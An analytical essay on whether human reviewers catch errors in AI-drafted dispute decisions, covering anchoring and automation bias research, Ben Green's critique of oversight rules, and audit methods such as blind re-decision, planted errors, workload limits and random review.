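Even a diligent reviewer can go wrong because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first figure they see. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* reports experiments in which arbitrators were prone to anchoring, as judges are. Those experiments did not involve AI, and nobody seems to have published one in which arbitrators check AI drafts.

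People's estimates depend on the order in which they see information. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number and some background information. When they saw the number first, their estimates were on average about 51 percent of the way from that number to the true value. When they saw the background first, their estimates were 68 percent of the way. Suppose the drywall subcontractor deserves $40,000 and the AI drafts an award of $20,000. At those rates, an arbitrator who saw the draft first would award about $30,200, and one who read the evidence first would award about $33,600, which is still about $6,400 too little.

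In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the expert, but it does harm when the AI is wrong and the expert was right.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without advice, but only 1 percent of the time with it. Paying people who received advice for accuracy raised their rate to 7 percent and made them more likely to override the advice. A reviewer who can't tell from two blurry photographs whether a lamp is the right colour ought to ask the parties for more evidence, and a platform should make asking as easy as approving the draft.

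The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Studies of experts doing realistic work found little or no automation bias. Professional arbitrators may therefore do better than the worst experiments suggest, although those who have to clear hundreds of small claims a week may feel little stake in each one.

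Even when a reviewer approves a wrong draft, it is hard to prove that automation bias was the cause, because she might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare hers with. An operator can show that a group of reviewers leans towards the AI, but it can rarely show that this bias affected a particular decision.

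### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people generally can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as these rules require. The rules still reassure the public, so they can legitimise flawed systems that agencies would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the employee who approved the decision takes the blame instead of the agency and the company that built the tool.

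Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review both.

One reply is that he underestimates people. The judges in the risk-score trial often disagreed with the algorithm, and the students in Los Angeles caught most of the AI's mistakes. Perhaps the best evidence for this reply comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child-protection workers decided which reports to investigate. Giving workers an algorithm's prediction reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent, and the workers did not follow the prediction mechanically. The researchers estimate that workers and algorithm together would also do better than the algorithm alone.

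These results count against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. But the judges' overrides brought no measurable benefit, and the students barely improved on the AI, so the results also partly support Green. It seems that human oversight sometimes works, but that having a human present doesn't show whether it does.

Anna's checking was better than none, but Beth's made the results worse. Beth is therefore a counterexample to another reply, that even an imperfect check is better than none.

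A third response is to improve the rules. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act gives developers the job of making reviewers aware of automation bias, although the bias is also caused by working conditions and motivation, which the reviewer's employer controls. They want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would help, but a standard based on average results still couldn't show whether a particular platform's reviewers catch errors.

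Green's remedy is stronger than his diagnosis. Williams (2026) makes a similar complaint about legal work in *From Process to Evidence*. Courts tell lawyers to review AI drafts carefully, although there is little research on how often the tools fail or how easily people can detect the failures. An arbitration body or a marketplace could adapt Green's proposal by publishing d and f before advertising that a human checks every decision.

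### Tests and safeguards an operator can use

None of the following checks seems to be routine on ODR platforms. Courts and benefit agencies have tried some, and the rest come from experiments or other fields.

| Method | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A second person decides without seeing the draft | About 42 minutes per case, with three people as in Los Angeles | Research on court cases |
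| Known errors among the drafts | Preparing realistic errors and withdrawing them in time | Experiments, mostly outside dispute resolution |
| The reviewer decides before seeing the draft | Much of the time that AI would save | Experiments on testimony and in medicine |
| Workload limits | More staff | US Social Security hearings |
| Recorded reasons for agreeing | About a minute per draft | Borrowed from data protection guidance |
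| Review of randomly chosen drafts | Staff time, and some drafts go unreviewed | US veterans' appeals |

### Deciding the changed cases again

The easiest way to find out whether review helps is to check only the drafts that the reviewer changed. She can't fix or spoil a draft without changing it, so the operator doesn't need to know the AI's overall error rate. The operator gives each of these files to a second person who sees neither the AI's draft nor the reviewer's decision. For Anna, this would show 30 corrections and 19 new mistakes, a net gain of 11.

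The second person can be wrong too. Using the majority view of three people, as Worledge and colleagues did, would take about 35 hours for Anna's 49 changed drafts. The operator should mix in some drafts that she approved, so that the second group can't assume that every file is controversial. If it picks these at random, it can also estimate how many errors she missed, much as a random audit does for decisions that nobody appealed.

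One batch of 1,000 drafts may not be enough. A reviewer whose changes were no better than coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 19 about 15 percent of the time. If the same pattern continued over 2,000 drafts, this would fall to about 3 percent. Beth's 6 corrections and 43 mistakes would be conclusive after one batch.

The operator can then judge whether the review is worth the time. At four minutes per draft, Anna spends about 67 hours on 1,000 drafts, or 6 hours for each error she removes on balance. That is clearly worthwhile for $40,000 construction claims, but for claims over $60 lamps, it would cost less to refund every doubtful claim.

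### Planting known errors

An operator can measure the catch rate directly by writing incorrect drafts for closed cases with known outcomes and mixing them into the reviewer's work. With 50 planted errors, Anna would catch about 25 and Beth about 5, so even this small test would distinguish them. The test would take each of them a little over three hours. The platform must withdraw the planted drafts before any party receives one.

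The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

The errors used to test reviewers have to be plausible. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who were reporting illegal content under the Digital Services Act with an AI's help. When the AI suggested the wrong legal provision, they were much more likely to find the right one if the suggestion was plainly irrelevant than if it was nearly right. A test full of absurd errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. In the same experiment, "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against different options instead of defending one, raised the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

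An operator should plant errors in favour of each side and report the results for each side separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruiters who considered the candidates that software scored highly but rejected low scorers with a click. Similarly, a reviewer of refund claims could read every approval, because approvals cost the company money, but skim the refusals.

Planted errors make mistakes more common than usual, which may keep the reviewer unusually alert, so the operator should plant them sparingly over several months. They also don't measure f, the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct drafts. Measuring f with drafts known to be correct takes many more cases. With 400 such drafts, Anna would spoil about 8 and Beth about 18, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance. Deciding again the cases the reviewer changed is a better way to find this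 kind of mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

The experiments on weighing testimony supported this order. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews other research in which making people commit to a judgment first, or temporarily withholding information, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

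Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may be why the Los Angeles assistant's links were useful, since a student could click on a date of last payment to check it. A reviewer has no similarly easy way to check a long, well-written argument for the AI's conclusion.

To save time, an operator could require reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's draft in only a random tenth of cases. It could then compare how often reviewers reach the AI's outcome in those cases and in the rest. If they agree with the AI 85 percent of the time when they decide first and 95 percent when they see the draft first, seeing the draft is changing about one decision in ten. Some of those changes will be improvements, so a second person should decide a sample of cases from both groups.

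### Limiting the workload

Reviewers can't catch errors in pages they have no time to open. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all with nine. Unlike software, people tire, so a human reviewer would probably do worse at the end of a long day.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that in 2013 the US Social Security Administration capped its judges at 960 decisions a year as part of an effort to improve quality. The cap allows about two hours per decision, compared with four minutes for the default judgments in Los Angeles. In a survey the paper cites, 65 percent of US asylum officers said they lacked the time to decide cases thoroughly.

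A small-claims platform can't spend two hours on each case, and it can't derive the right quota from another agency's. It could give randomly chosen reviewers a lower quota for a month and see how many more planted errors they catch. Halving the quota doubles the cost of review, so reviewers would need to catch many more errors to justify it.

### Recording reasons for agreeing

Reviewers usually have to explain why they changed a draft but not why they approved it, which makes approval the easier choice. The ICO advises organisations to log overrides with reasons and to record what reviewers considered in making their final decisions. Requiring a reason for each approval would reduce this imbalance. If each reason took one minute to write, Anna's 951 approvals would take about 16 more hours.

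Reminding reviewers to check for errors may improve their written reasons more than their decisions. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) gave AI models acting as judges a lawyer's submission that contained a planted error. Reminding the models of their duty to check raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the error from 9 to 25 percent. The models rarely adopted the error even without the reminder, and the reminder didn't change how often they did. A ruling can be correct even if the judge never checked the point, and human reviewers can learn to write "I agree with the analysis" by rote.

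Specific questions about the evidence are harder to answer without reading it. The platform could ask the reviewer which page of which exhibit decided the case, then check a sample of the answers. In the lamp dispute, the reviewer would enter the date and postcode from the carrier's scan.

### Fifteen years of checking veterans' appeals

The longest test of review in adjudication involved drafts written by people. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over disability benefits. For almost 15 years, the board randomly chose 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for review. Experienced staff attorneys read each chosen draft and wrote to the judge about any legal error so the judge could correct it before the board issued the decision.

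The board chose the drafts at random, so the researchers could compare them fairly with the rest of nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won. Appeals are an imperfect measure of error, but some difference should have appeared if the attorneys had been fixing many serious mistakes.

Meanwhile, the board was telling Congress that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that the reviewers used a very lenient definition of error. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The board used the same review both to correct errors and to produce its accuracy figure, so every error the attorneys reported lowered that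 figure.

An ODR operator can repeat the random comparison for outcomes such as appeals and payment. It can measure accuracy without issuing unreviewed decisions, because it already has the AI's draft and the reviewer's version of every case. No one who benefits from a good score should choose the planted errors or decide which overrides were right. That includes the reviewers' manager, whose budget may depend on the result.

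The operator should also use the results to improve the system. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the veterans' board was still checking random drafts every month but hadn't fully assessed what caused the most common errors. If Anna corrects the same mistake in 12 of her 30 successful overrides, the operator should fix the instructions that produce it, then measure her again on the remaining errors.
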